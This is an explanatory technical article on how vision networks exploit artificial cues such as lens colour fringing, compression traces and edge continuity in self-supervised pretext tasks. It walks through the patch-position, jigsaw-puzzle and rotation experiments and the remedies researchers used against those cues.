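# Artificial cues in image and video datasets: how networks solve a task by reading the lens, the camera and the file

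## What an artificial cue is, and why a held-out test set misses it

An artificial cue is a signal in an image or video that helps predict the right answer to a task but comes from how the file was made, not from the scene it shows. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell whether a video was playing forwards or backwards, and defined such signals as "cues introduced during video production, not from the visual world". The definition also applies to photographs. A network that uses these cues can score well and still have learned almost nothing about what the pictures show. One network has used colour fringes from camera lenses (chromatic aberration) to locate a patch within a photograph, and another has used black borders and camera movement to tell the direction of a video.

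Artificial cues get into a file during capture, compression and editing. At capture, the lens and the sensor add their own faults to the picture, and the person filming adds habits, such as the camera movements that Wei and colleagues give as their example. Compression then alters the picture to save space. Many video formats, including H.264, store frames as changes from other frames, often earlier ones, so the file may carry a trace of the direction in which the software encoded it. Editing adds marks such as black bars, logos and resized frames. These steps don't always happen in this order, and a clip that someone edits and uploads may go through compression several times, so the marks accumulate.

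### How a network learns, and what it learns first

Most work on artificial cues concerns convolutional networks. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Its first layer consists of small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels wide. The layer slides each filter across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge beside a light one. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, until the last layer produces one score for each possible answer.

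The weights start as random numbers. During training, the program runs a labelled example through the network, a formula called the loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and an optimiser changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this for a million or more examples. The loss doesn't depend on how the network reached its scores, so if a filter that responds to a faint green fringe reduces the error as much as one that responds to fur, training favours both equally.

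Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, where the intended rule would still work. In a small demonstration, they trained a three-layer network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left corner and every moon in one of the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the positions changed. It had learned to use position, although it could also have separated the training pictures by shape or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels.

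Geirhos and colleagues point out in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have used location in that way. It applies the same filters everywhere, which makes location hard to use. But a recording fault that varies across the frame makes the pixel values depend on location, and a filter can detect that.

Networks learn the shortcut instead of the shape partly because it is easier to learn, and partly because the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, adds that the unwanted signal can be more reliable than the features that ought to matter, when those features are noisier. This fits many artificial cues, since a given lens or codec varies much less than dogs do.

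Shortcuts are a wider class than artificial cues. A network that recognises cows by the grass behind them is using a shortcut, but the grass was really part of the scene. The survey calls this kind of correlation world-induced and distinguishes it from correlations that come from how people collected the data. It gives the example of a bird dataset in which only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature. Artificial cues are mostly of this second kind. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines a dataset artefact formally. Let *D* be the distribution the training examples came from and *D\** the ideal distribution, which represents the task people want the network to learn. A feature *f* is a dataset artefact if *f*(*x*) correlates with the label *y* in *D* but not in *D\**.

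That definition leaves out artificial cues that hold in any collection. A lens that displaces one colour in proportion to the distance from the centre of the frame does so in every photograph it takes. A shortcut here therefore means any way of solving the training task that does not require learning what the designers wanted the network to learn, whether or not it works elsewhere.

### Pretext tasks, chance level and transfer

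A network can solve a task without learning what its designers wanted, and this gap is widest when nobody cares about the task itself. Pretext tasks are of this kind. Researchers invented them because human labels are expensive, while the labels for a pretext task come free with the data. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut one patch from a photograph and a second from one of the eight positions around it, then trained a network to predict which position the second patch came from. The program that cut the patches had already recorded the answer. The position is of no use in itself, but the researchers hoped that a network could place a cat's ear relative to its eye only if it had learned something about cats.

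Accuracy on such a task should be compared with chance, the accuracy of random guessing. Chance is 12.5% for eight equally common positions and 50% for telling forward video from backward, if both are equally common. Wei and colleagues ensured this by feeding every video to the network both ways. When some answers are more common than others, accuracy should also be compared with that of always giving the most common answer. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives the example of a system with 90% accuracy on data where 95% of the samples belong to one class, which is worse than always naming that class. Accuracy above chance proves that the network found a signal but doesn't identify which one.

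Researchers therefore judge a pretext task by transfer, which means they reuse the trained network for a task people care about and measure how much the earlier training helped. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled version of this test in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. They trained a network to tell whether a small photograph was upright or had been turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to name the object in the picture, one of ten kinds. The classifier reached 81.8% when the network had been trained on clean photographs. It reached only 17.8%, against a chance level of 10%, when they had drawn a small arrow in a corner of each training photograph whose direction revealed the rotation. The network could solve the pretext task by reading the arrow, and it learned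 almost nothing about objects.

For object detection, where a program must draw a box around every dog or bus in a photograph, plain accuracy does not work, since there is no fixed list of questions to get right. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). Henderson and Ferrari (2016), in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, set out how the PASCAL VOC benchmark, a collection of photographs with twenty kinds of object, computes it:

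1. The detector attaches a confidence score to each box. A box is a hit if it overlaps a real object of its class by more than 50% (the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together) and no higher-scored box matches the same object.
2. Going down the list from the most confident box, one notes precision, the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall, the share of real objects found so far.
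3. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, once any dips in the curve have been filled in. The mean over all classes is the mAP, usually given on a scale from 0 to 100.

Suppose a class has two real objects and three predicted boxes, which are a hit, a false alarm and a hit when ranked from most to least confident. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and two thirds from there on, so the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 83 out of 100.

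On the 2007 edition of the benchmark, Doersch and colleagues' detector scored 39.8 when it was trained only on PASCAL's photographs, and up to 46.3 when it was first trained on the patch task. An earlier detector that was first trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million human-labelled photographs, scored 54.2. The networks differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough, but the patch task, which needs no human labels, improved the score by a little under half as much as ImageNet did.

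### What a random split carries over

Transfer is a slow and indirect check, and most projects never run it. Researchers usually rely on a held-out test set instead. They shuffle their collection, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest; Wei and colleagues used 70% for training and 30% for testing. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help with new ones, but it does not catch an artificial cue.

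Suppose that a collection holds 10,000 clips, half of them reversed, and that a trace of the editing software gives away the right answer in 40% of them. A network learns to use the trace wherever it occurs. On the other 60% it has to go by the content, and there it gets 70% right. Its accuracy on the training clips is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82, or 82%.

A random draw puts the trace into about 1,200 of the 3,000 test clips, and the count typically strays from that by only twenty or so. The held-out accuracy is therefore also 82%. It matches the training accuracy, as researchers hope, but the network still gets only 70% on clips without the trace. Collecting more clips from the same source does not help, because the larger the collection, the more closely the training and test sets match in their share of traces.

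In general, if a trace determines the answer for a share *p* of the examples and content gives accuracy *q* on the rest, the measured accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. This overstates what the network can do from content by *p*(1 − *q*), here 12 points. Nobody can work out *p* and *q* from the measured accuracy alone. A network that had learned nothing from content, and guessed with 50% accuracy wherever the trace was missing, would also score 82% if the trace appeared in 64% of the clips. So would a network that used only content and was right 82% of the time.

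The example also makes the optimistic assumption that the trace did not harm what the network learned about content. Minderer and colleagues' arrow suggests otherwise. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates learning the unwanted feature from losing the wanted ones, and finds that both effects are spread through the whole network, with the loss mostly in the deeper layers. If a new collection ties the trace to the opposite answer, the network is wrong on all of the 40% of cases with the trace, and its accuracy falls further, to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, which is below chance.

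Ferrer and colleagues warn that if the training and test data come from the same dataset, the problem "will not be seen in the results". This has long been known, but random splits are still used, and *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, lists optimistic estimates among their faults. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals that were new to it. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the patient for the scan, and it based much of its prediction on the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

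Testing at new hospitals exposed that cue because their tokens and pneumonia rates were different. Testing on a separate collection, which Ferrer and colleagues recommend, reveals a cue only when it differs between the two collections. If both come from similar cameras or went through the same compression software, the cue may well be present in both, and the second test will look as reassuring as the first.

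### When a trace is legitimate evidence

Whether a trace is a problem depends on the task. Minderer and colleagues observe that for any shortcut, one can think of a task that depends on it. A watermark spoils a rotation task because its lettering shows which way is up, but a watermark detector should respond to it. In the 2024 survey's bird example, the water behind a duck is a distraction if the task is to classify the bird by its features, but it is the relevant evidence for classifying the bird by habitat.

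Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers decide such cases. Very few of the 65 papers in their first round of reading used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on unseen data, whether a person would use it, or whether it could do harm. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable is a "situated judgment" and not a fixed statistical property.

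These tests can easily give different results for artificial cues. Marks left by the lens may remain predictive on unseen photographs, though hardly anyone looking at a picture would use them. They are good evidence for a forensic examiner who wants to know whether somebody has cropped the photograph, but a shortcut for someone who wants a network to learn what a cat looks like.

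## Colour fringing from the lens in the patch-position task

Doersch and colleagues modelled their patch task on a method that already worked for text. A program that learns to predict the words around a given word also learns a useful numerical description of each word, without being told what any of them mean. The direct equivalent for photographs would be to predict the pixels around a patch, which is far harder because one kind of object can appear as an enormous variety of pixels. Another option was to swap a patch for one from a different photograph and train a network to detect the swap, but differences in colour and lighting would have revealed it. They instead took both patches from the same photograph, where colour and lighting match, and trained a network to predict how the two were arranged.

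So they were already looking out for shortcuts when they designed the task. The one they missed came from the camera lens.

### The task and its precautions

The training photographs came from ImageNet, without their labels. A program resized each one to between 150,000 and 450,000 pixels and cut a grid of 96-pixel-wide square patches from it. The network received two neighbouring patches and had to output a probability for each of the eight possible positions of the second patch relative to the first.

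Doersch and colleagues wanted the network to learn about objects. They built it as two identical halves that share the same weights. Each half turns one patch into a list of numbers, and only the last layers combine the two lists. They expected each half to do most of the recognising on its own, and they could later detach one half to use on single images. But this layout also favours any signal that shows where in the photograph a single patch came from, because the locations of the two patches determine the answer.

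The precautions dealt with the border between the patches. If two patches touch, a network can match a line or a texture that runs from one into the other without recognising anything. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of 48 pixels, half the width of a patch. A long line can still cross the gap, so they also moved each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction. They shrank some patches to as few as 100 pixels in total and enlarged them again, so that the network would cope with coarse pictures.

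In *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, a follow-up to the patch task, Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017) doubted that the random movement helps much, because a convolutional network can match simple patterns at any offset. They were also unsure how much harm such matching does, since it may help a network form its first simple filters. Neither the gap nor the movement affects a signal that lies inside each patch.

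### How a lens marks the position of a patch

Glass bends light of different colours by different amounts. A ray that meets the surface of a lens at an angle *θ* continues inside the glass at an angle *θ*<sub>f</sub>, and Snell's law relates the two:

*n* sin *θ* = *n*<sub>f</sub> sin *θ*<sub>f</sub>

Here *n* and *n*<sub>f</sub> are the refractive indices of the air and the glass. The index of glass depends on the wavelength, so the red and blue parts of a white ray reach the sensor at slightly different points. Lens makers counter this by combining elements made of different glass. Two elements can make two wavelengths meet at the same point, but never all of them, and the remaining error appears as a magenta or green halo along high-contrast edges.

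Johnson and Farid (2006), in *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Chromatic Aberration*, worked out the geometry of lateral chromatic aberration to detect doctored photographs. To a good approximation, each colour channel is a slightly enlarged or shrunken copy of the others, with a common centre at or near the middle of the picture. Chromatic aberration also has a longitudinal form, in which the colours come into focus at different depths and some channels are blurrier than others, but the lateral form is the one that reveals a patch's position.

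If the lens shrinks the green channel towards the centre by a fraction *k*, a point whose red and blue light lands at distance *r* from the centre has its green light at (1 − *k*)*r*. This shifts green towards the centre by *k* × *r* relative to red and blue. With *k* = 0.001 and *r* = 1,000 pixels, the fringe is one pixel wide. It is half a pixel wide at 500 pixels from the centre and vanishes at the centre. A white object on a dark background gets a green rim on the side facing the centre, where the green image extends past the other two, and a magenta rim on the far side, where only red and blue are left.

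The direction of the shift gives the bearing of the patch and its size gives the distance. Take a point 600 pixels to the right of the centre and 800 pixels above it, which puts it 1,000 pixels away. Its green light moves 0.6 pixels to the left and 0.8 pixels down. If *d* is this shift and *p* the position, both written as arrows with a horizontal and a vertical part, then

*d* = −*k* *p*, and so *p* = −*d*/*k*.

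For two patches, *p*₂ − *p*₁ = −(*d*₂ − *d*₁)/*k*. A second patch one grid spacing (144 pixels) to the right of the first has a shift of 0.744 pixels to the left and 0.8 down. Subtracting the first shift from the second leaves 0.144 pixels to the left, so the second patch must lie to the right of the first.

The relative position is in one respect easier to recover than the absolute one. Lenses differ in *k*, and Johnson and Farid note that the centre of the fringing often differs from the centre of the picture. Both cause errors in an estimate of where a patch lies in the frame. In the patch task, however, the network only has to choose one of eight directions. The size of *k* doesn't change the direction, and an off-centre lens axis shifts both position estimates equally, so the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only the sign of *k* matters, and Doersch and colleagues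 report that green is commonly the channel that shrinks.

Measurements support *k* = 0.001 (0.1%) as realistic. Johnson and Farid photographed a backlit board with regularly spaced holes through two Nikon zoom lenses at many settings, and found scale factors between channels from 0.9987 to 1.0009. These fall on both sides of 1, so a channel that shrinks at one setting may grow at another. Imatest's *Chromatic Aberration AKA Color fringing*, the documentation of a camera-testing program, rates fringing between 0.08% and 0.15% of the distance from the centre as moderate, meaning somewhat visible in large prints.

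The network received much smaller pictures than the camera produced. Resizing reduces *r* but doesn't change *k*. In a photograph of 450,000 pixels with sides in the ratio 4:3, the corners are about 480 pixels from the centre, and with *k* = 0.001 the fringe there is just under half a pixel wide. A filter can still detect this, because if a sharp edge between black and white moves by half a pixel in green alone, the green value of a pixel on the edge changes by half its full range while red and blue stay the same.

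A difference of 0.144 pixels between neighbouring patches is harder to measure, but even a rough idea of one patch's location narrows down the answer. A patch in the top left corner of the grid has only three neighbours. A network that can tell a patch is in that corner has a one in three chance of guessing right, against one in eight otherwise. In the 450,000-pixel photograph above, the grid fits five by four patches, and 14 of the 20 are on the border.

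The cue isn't available in every patch. The fringe is visible on edges that run across the line to the centre, but according to Imatest's documentation it doesn't show on edges that run along that line, because there the shifted green copy slides along the edge. A patch of clear sky has no edges, so it shows no fringe. Johnson and Farid had to use only high-contrast parts of each photograph, but from a single block of 300 by 300 pixels they could estimate the direction of the shift to within about 15 degrees, on average, of the estimate from the whole photograph. That is smaller than the 45 degrees between neighbouring directions in the patch task, but their blocks had about ten times the area of a patch and came from uncompressed files. JPEG compression weakens the signal without removing it. At a quality setting of 75 out of 100, the average error of their whole-photograph estimates, measured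 against the calibrated lens, rose from 20 to 29 degrees.

The age of the photographs probably mattered too. According to Imatest, many cameras since about 2011 have corrected the fringes themselves, almost perfectly if they rescale the colour channels before filling in the colours missing at each pixel. Doersch and colleagues trained on the 2012 edition of ImageNet, so few of their photographs can have come from those cameras.

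### How Doersch and colleagues found the cue

Doersch and colleagues saw the first sign of the problem when they checked which patches the network treated as similar. They ran patches through one half of the network and compared the resulting lists of numbers to find each patch's nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar lists. A patch showing a car wheel should retrieve other wheels. In early experiments, though, some patches retrieved others that had similar colour fringing and came from the same position in the photograph, regardless of what those patches showed.

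The nearest-neighbour search reveals absolute position because it examines the description of each patch separately, before the network combines the two. The pretext accuracy couldn't have shown this, since it counts right answers however the network reached them. The network had not been trained to predict absolute positions, and the content of the patches could not easily explain why they appeared in the search.

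To confirm the suspicion, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but it did surprisingly well on some photographs. On the best 10% of photographs, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. The paper doesn't give the unit, so only the ratio of the two errors is meaningful. In one example, placing a photograph's patches at their predicted positions roughly restored the original layout.

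The network did well on only some photographs, which is consistent with the optics. Many lenses produce little fringing, and a cropped photograph no longer has the lens axis at its centre.

### Colour projection

Doersch and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which change the colours of a patch before the network receives it. The first, projection, removes the difference between green and magenta. Treat each pixel as a list of three numbers for red, green and blue. The direction in which colours change from magenta to green is *a* = [−1, 2, −1], since green goes up as red and blue go down. To remove that direction, one works out how much of it a pixel contains and subtracts this amount. Written as a matrix by which every pixel is multiplied, this is

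*B* = *I* − *a*ᵀ*a*/(*aa*ᵀ)

where *I* is the matrix that leaves every colour unchanged. The term *aa*ᵀ is the squared length of *a*, which is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and *a*ᵀ*a* is the three-by-three table of products of its entries. Carrying out the subtraction gives:

- new red = 5/6 red + 1/3 green − 1/6 blue
- new green = 1/3 red + 1/3 green + 1/3 blue
- new blue = −1/6 red + 1/3 green + 5/6 blue

Pure green, (0, 1, 0), becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), a dark grey. Pure magenta, (1, 0, 1), becomes (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), a light grey. Greys, including black and white, stay the same because they contain equal amounts of all three colours and so have no component along *a*. The two coloured rims of a white object therefore turn grey. The change is almost impossible to see in the example photograph that Doersch and colleagues print.

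With projected colours, the coordinate network's error on the best 10% of photographs rose from 0.255 to 0.321. Its advantage over guessing the centre fell from 0.116 to 0.050, about 43% of its original value.

Some of the remainder may come from the content of the photographs rather than the lens. Skies are usually at the top and floors at the bottom, so a network can legitimately infer something about position from them. Selecting the tenth of the photographs on which a network did best also makes the result look better, because the error on them will be below the network's average even if the difference is due to luck. The paper doesn't say whether the figure for guessing the centre comes from the same photographs.

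The projection also leaves part of the fringing in place. Subtracting the third line above from the first cancels green and shows that new red minus new blue equals red minus blue, so any misalignment between red and blue remains unchanged. Imatest's documentation gives an example from a Canon EOS 40D in which aligning the channels to green requires shrinking red by 0.024% and enlarging blue by 0.062%. Red and blue are therefore 0.086% apart, while green is only 0.019% from their midpoint. For a photograph like this one, the projection would remove only the smaller part of the colour fringe.

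Even where red and blue coincide, a faint trace remains, because the green rim and the magenta rim turn into different greys. On a white object against black, the rim facing the centre has a third of full brightness and the far rim has two thirds. This difference still depends on direction, but it would be a much weaker cue than the colours were, because ordinary blur also produces greys along edges.

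*Dissecting Image Crops* (2020), a later study of lens traces in cropped photographs, lists several other lens faults that don't depend on colour, including vignetting, the darkening of a photograph towards its edges. Doersch and colleagues could have separated these explanations by training the coordinate network on a single colour channel, but they report no such test. The network would have had no second channel to compare, so any remaining advantage would have had to come from content, the choice of photographs or faults that don't involve colour.

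### Colour dropping, and what the treated networks learned

The second remedy, colour dropping, does reduce each patch to a single channel. The program picks two of the three channels at random and replaces them with faint noise, about a hundredth as strong as the variation in the remaining channel. A fringe is a displacement of one channel against another, so the network cannot detect it from one channel alone. However, the network never sees two colours together during training, although the task it is meant for uses full-colour photographs.

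On the PASCAL detection benchmark, the two remedies performed much the same. Dropping colours gave the best score, 46.3 mAP, and projecting them gave 45.7, compared with 39.8 without patch training. The difference of 0.6 is too small to rank the remedies, and without sofas, one of the twenty classes, projection would be marginally ahead. Dropping scored 42.6 on sofas and projection only 28.4, but projection did better on birds, for instance, with 33.5 against 29.6.

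So the network did learn something about objects from the treated task, and a larger network learned considerably more. With a 16-layer design, the detector scored 42.4 without patch training, 61.7 with it and 68.6 after training on ImageNet's human labels. Patch training gave almost three quarters of the improvement that the human labels gave, which would hardly be possible if the network had learned only to recognise lens faults.

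Accuracy on the patch task was modest. Doersch and colleagues tested 256 pairs of patches from each of 500 PASCAL photographs, and the network placed 38.4% of them correctly, compared with 12.5% by chance. People did about as well. On ImageNet, the network scored 39.5% on the training photographs and 40.3% on photographs held back from training, so it had not memorised its examples.

A network that could measure every fringe precisely would be right nearly all the time, so an accuracy of 38.4% rules out the network solving the whole task from fringing. It could still be using fringing for some pairs. If content alone gave 35% accuracy and a leftover fringing cue gave the answer for one pair in twenty, the total would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.35, or about 38%.

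Doersch and colleagues also repeated the test with patches taken only from within the boxes that mark objects in PASCAL. They expected the task to be easier there, because the parts of an object have a fixed arrangement. Accuracy barely changed, at 39.2%, though it reached 45.6% for cars. They concluded that the network is almost as sensitive to the layout of the rest of a scene as to objects. That is plausible, but a cue spread over the whole frame would produce the same pattern.

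Doersch and colleagues report neither a detection score nor a patch-task accuracy for a network trained on patches with the original colours, which would have helped to settle the matter. The gain in detection score from 39.8 to about 46 therefore combines the effects of patch training and colour treatment. They showed that a network can learn to locate patches by the fringes and that their remedies make this harder, but they didn't measure how much the fringes had reduced detection performance.

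Mundhenk and colleagues later ran the missing comparison between colour dropping and no treatment, and dropping did worse. They trained otherwise identical networks on the patch task, then retrained them to name bird species and car models, averaging three runs for each condition. The networks reached 65.0% on birds and 80.2% on cars with untreated colours, and 62.4% and 79.7% with dropped colours. Birds are the harder test for this remedy because people tell many species apart by their colour patterns. A network that never receives two colour channels at once has difficulty forming filters that respond to one colour next to another, which networks trained on labelled ImageNet photographs do form. The small loss on cars puzzled Mundhenk and colleagues, because a car's colour is little help in identifying its model.

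Other researchers faced the same trade-off. *Representation Learning by Learning to Count* (2017), which used a different pretext task with the same lens problem, found that removing colour completely made transfer worse, and used grey pictures for 67% of the training and colour for the rest. *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning* (2017) kept colour dropping for the patch task but also explored remedies that would interfere less with the other tasks trained at the same time.

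The fringes may still have done harm despite these results. Colour dropping removes the fringes and useful colour information together, so a lower score shows only that losing the colour outweighed any gain from removing the fringes. Measuring the harm from the fringes requires a treatment that disrupts the alignment of the channels but leaves the network most of the colour. Researchers tried this next with jigsaw puzzles.

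## Colour fringing in jigsaw puzzles, and the methods used to remove it

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, extended the patch task from two patches to nine. They shifted the colour channels of each patch against one another by small random amounts to hide the fringes, and also measured the results without these shifts.

### The puzzle and its shortcuts

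Noroozi and Favaro's program cut a square out of a photograph, divided it into a three-by-three grid, took a tile 64 pixels wide from a random place in each cell, and shuffled the nine tiles. It chose from a fixed list of up to 1,000 of the 362,880 possible orders, and the network had to identify which one it had used. The network received all nine tiles at once, which makes the task less ambiguous than the patch task. Two tiles of plain fur could each fit in several places, but no two tiles can have the same place, so the other seven narrow down the choice.

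Noroozi and Favaro kept the layout of the patch-task network, but with nine branches instead of two. They did not stack the tiles into a single input because a network built that way tends to compare textures across tiles instead of recognising the parts of an object.

They listed several ways to solve the puzzle without recognising anything, and countered each of them:

- If a photograph always appears in the same shuffled order, the network can learn to attach a position to each tile without comparing it with the others. The program showed each photograph in 69 different orders on average, from a list chosen so that the tiles moved around as much as possible.
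- Neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast. The program normalised each tile separately, which gave all of them the same mean and the same spread of pixel values.
- Edges continue from one tile into the next. The random placement of tiles within their cells left a gap, whose average Noroozi and Favaro give as 11 pixels in one passage and 21 in another.
- Chromatic aberration varies with the position of a tile. The program kept only the central square of each photograph, turned 30% of the training pictures grey, and shifted the colour channels of every tile in the rest by up to 2 pixels at random.

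The fringes in these pictures were already narrow. If green shrinks by 0.1%, the fringe at the corners of a square 255 pixels wide is 0.18 pixels, compared with almost half a pixel in the larger photographs of the patch task. The random shifts can be over ten times as large as that 0.18-pixel fringe. They have to differ from tile to tile, because a shift common to all nine tiles would cancel out when the network compared them. Because the shifts are whole numbers of pixels, a network that could measure the misalignment exactly could still recover a tile's position from the fractional part, although that is much harder than detecting a green rim.

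### What each remedy was worth

Noroozi and Favaro then left out one remedy at a time and measured how often the network solved the puzzle and how well it detected objects on PASCAL after retraining.

| Remedy left out | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 52.6 |
| Random colour shifts | 89 | 51.1 |
| Gap between tiles | 98 | 47.7 |
| Normalisation of each tile | 90 | 43.5 |

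The top row matches their result for a list of 100 orders, so chance was probably 1%.

Leaving out any one of these precautions made the network better at the puzzle but worse at detecting objects, so a higher pretext score can go with worse features. The size of the rise is also a poor guide to how much worse they get. Without the gap between tiles, puzzle accuracy rose by 10 points and detection fell by 4.9, whereas without normalisation, puzzle accuracy rose by only 2 points and detection fell by 9.1.

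Puzzle accuracy and detection scores sometimes rise together. With a list of 1,000 tile orders, choosing more distinct orders raised puzzle accuracy from 54% to 71% and detection from 50.2 to 53.2, because the network no longer had to tell apart orders that were nearly the same. Cutting the list from 100 orders to 6 also raised puzzle accuracy, from 88% to 99%, but detection fell from 52.6 to 49.7. Higher puzzle accuracy can therefore mean either that the task has become clearer or that it has become too easy.

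The colour shifts raised the detection score by 1.5 points, the smallest gain of the three. This is probably more than noise, since five lists of between 35 and 100 orders all scored between 52.4 and 52.8. But it doesn't cleanly measure the harm done by fringing. Of the remedies for fringing, Noroozi and Favaro tested only the shifts separately, and they don't say whether the central crop and the grey pictures stayed in place. If they did, fringing without any remedy might have lowered the score by more. The shifts also add variety to the training pictures, which may have helped a little for reasons unrelated to the lens.

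Oddly, the paper's introduction lists "no need to handle chromatic aberration" as an advantage of the puzzle. The sentence may be left over from an earlier version, since most of the learned filters that Noroozi and Favaro print come from a network trained without the colour remedies. Some units in that network responded to dogs' heads and legs, so it learned about objects despite the fringes, and in that sense the claim is fair. But colour shifts raised the score by 1.5 points, over a third of the 4.2-point gap between the table's best row and the 56.8 scored by a network trained on ImageNet's human labels.

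### Blurring only the colour

Mundhenk and colleagues objected that shifting the channels acts much like blurring the picture, which might spoil the fine filters that a network forms in its first layer. They proposed chroma blurring instead, which blurs the colour and leaves the brightness sharp. The treated pictures look almost unchanged because people see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour.

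The program converts each picture from red, green and blue to Lab, a format with one channel for brightness and two for colour. It replaces every value in the two colour channels with the average over the surrounding square of 13 by 13 pixels, then converts the picture back. A fringe one pixel wide along a straight edge takes up 13 of the 169 pixels in such a square, so averaging reduces it to a thirteenth of its strength. A patch of red on a bird's breast survives if it is wider than the square. In one example, the green fringe on a goldfish's head turned the same red as the fish. Some trace of the fringe must remain in the brightness channel, because green contributes more to brightness than red or blue does, and displacing it slightly changes the brightness along an edge.

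When Mundhenk and colleagues replaced colour dropping with chroma blurring in the patch task, accuracy on bird species and car models rose by 1.45 points on average, and the score for classifying PASCAL photographs rose by 1.37. Most of this gain probably came from no longer dropping colours, since blurring beat no treatment by only 0.44 points.

Even that difference fell to 0.04 points once they added their other improvements to the task. In one of these, they turned some photographs upside down and made the network name the orientation as well as the arrangement of the patches. They suspect that this had already weakened the cue. Fringes form the same pattern around the centre whichever way up the picture is, so a network that relied on them alone would get the orientation wrong half the time with two orientations, or three quarters of the time with four. Turning the photographs without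 asking for the orientation brought no gain on average.

The fringes can still reveal the arrangement if the network works out the orientation from the content. Mundhenk and colleagues found first-layer filters that respond to fringing in the network trained this way, but none in the network trained with chroma blurring as well. Yet the two networks scored 75.96% and 76.00% on birds and cars. This is the best evidence from the patch task that a network can detect lens fringes with almost no loss of performance, provided the task also requires information the fringes don't contain.

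### Training a second network to remove the cues

All these remedies depend on somebody having noticed the cue. Minderer and colleagues wanted a method that would find cues by itself. They reasoned that a feature which makes a pretext task easy is also one that an opponent could easily remove to make the task hard, so they trained an image-altering network as the opponent:

1. The image-altering network takes in a training photograph and puts out a changed copy of it.
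2. The main network attempts the pretext task on the copy, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to reduce the error, as in ordinary training.
3. The optimiser adjusts the image-altering network in the opposite direction, so that the error grows, but adds a penalty for every change to the photograph.
4. Both networks train at the same time, so when the main network starts to use another cue, the image-altering network can learn to remove that one too.

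If *x* is the photograph and *A*(*x*) the changed copy, training makes the following sum as small as possible for the image-altering network:

−(error on the pretext task) + *λ* ‖*x* − *A*(*x*)‖²

The last part adds up the squared changes to all the pixel values, and *λ* sets how much they count. Without it, the image-altering network could simply blank out the picture. Because each change is squared before being added, small, local changes contribute little. Removing a thin colour fringe might change 200 pixel values by 0.1 each, which adds 200 × 0.01 = 2 before multiplying by *λ*. Removing an overall tint by changing one value in every pixel of a 224 × 224 picture by the same amount adds about 500.

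Minderer and colleagues first tested the method on a cue they had added themselves. In the small photographs of their rotation test, they shifted the colour channels in a direction that revealed how the program had rotated each picture. The classifier's accuracy at naming objects fell from 81.8% to 19.3%, nearly as low as with the arrow. With the image-altering network, it recovered to 73.5%. So misaligned colours can ruin what a network learns if they reveal every answer. Fringes from real lenses are a less reliable cue, which may be why removing them brought only modest gains in the patch and jigsaw tasks.

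For the patch-position task on ImageNet, the image-altering network mostly altered the colour fringes at high-contrast edges, even though it was given no information about lenses. For the jigsaw task, it made diffuse colour changes towards the borders of the picture and also altered edges in brightness. Minderer and colleagues conclude that a major shortcut in the jigsaw task was matching colours across the edges of neighbouring tiles. This agrees with Noroozi and Favaro's table, in which normalising the tiles helped far more than shifting the colour channels.

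They also tested these features with a classifier that had to name objects in ImageNet or types of scene, such as kitchens and airfields, in photographs from Places205. For patch position, adding the image-altering network raised accuracy from 40.2% to 42.1% on ImageNet and from 41.1% to 42.4% on Places205. For the jigsaw task, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 40.9% on ImageNet and from 39.0% to 40.9% on Places205. The networks used for comparison already had the usual hand-made remedies, so these gains are in addition to any from those remedies. The method could also replace colour dropping without loss, but not the normalisation of each patch's colours, probably because the penalty discourages overall colour shifts.

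Two things make the gains harder to interpret. Minderer and colleagues tried five values of *λ* and reported the best, which slightly favours the method over a baseline with nothing to tune. The image-altering network also cannot distinguish artificial cues from content, so the gains reflect the removal of whatever made the task easy, not only fringing. In the rotation task it hid watermarks, but it also altered dogs' eyes and noses, which a network ought to learn. For this reason, in most tasks the researchers also fed the main network unaltered photographs, and gave the final classifier that network's output for both the altered and the original picture.

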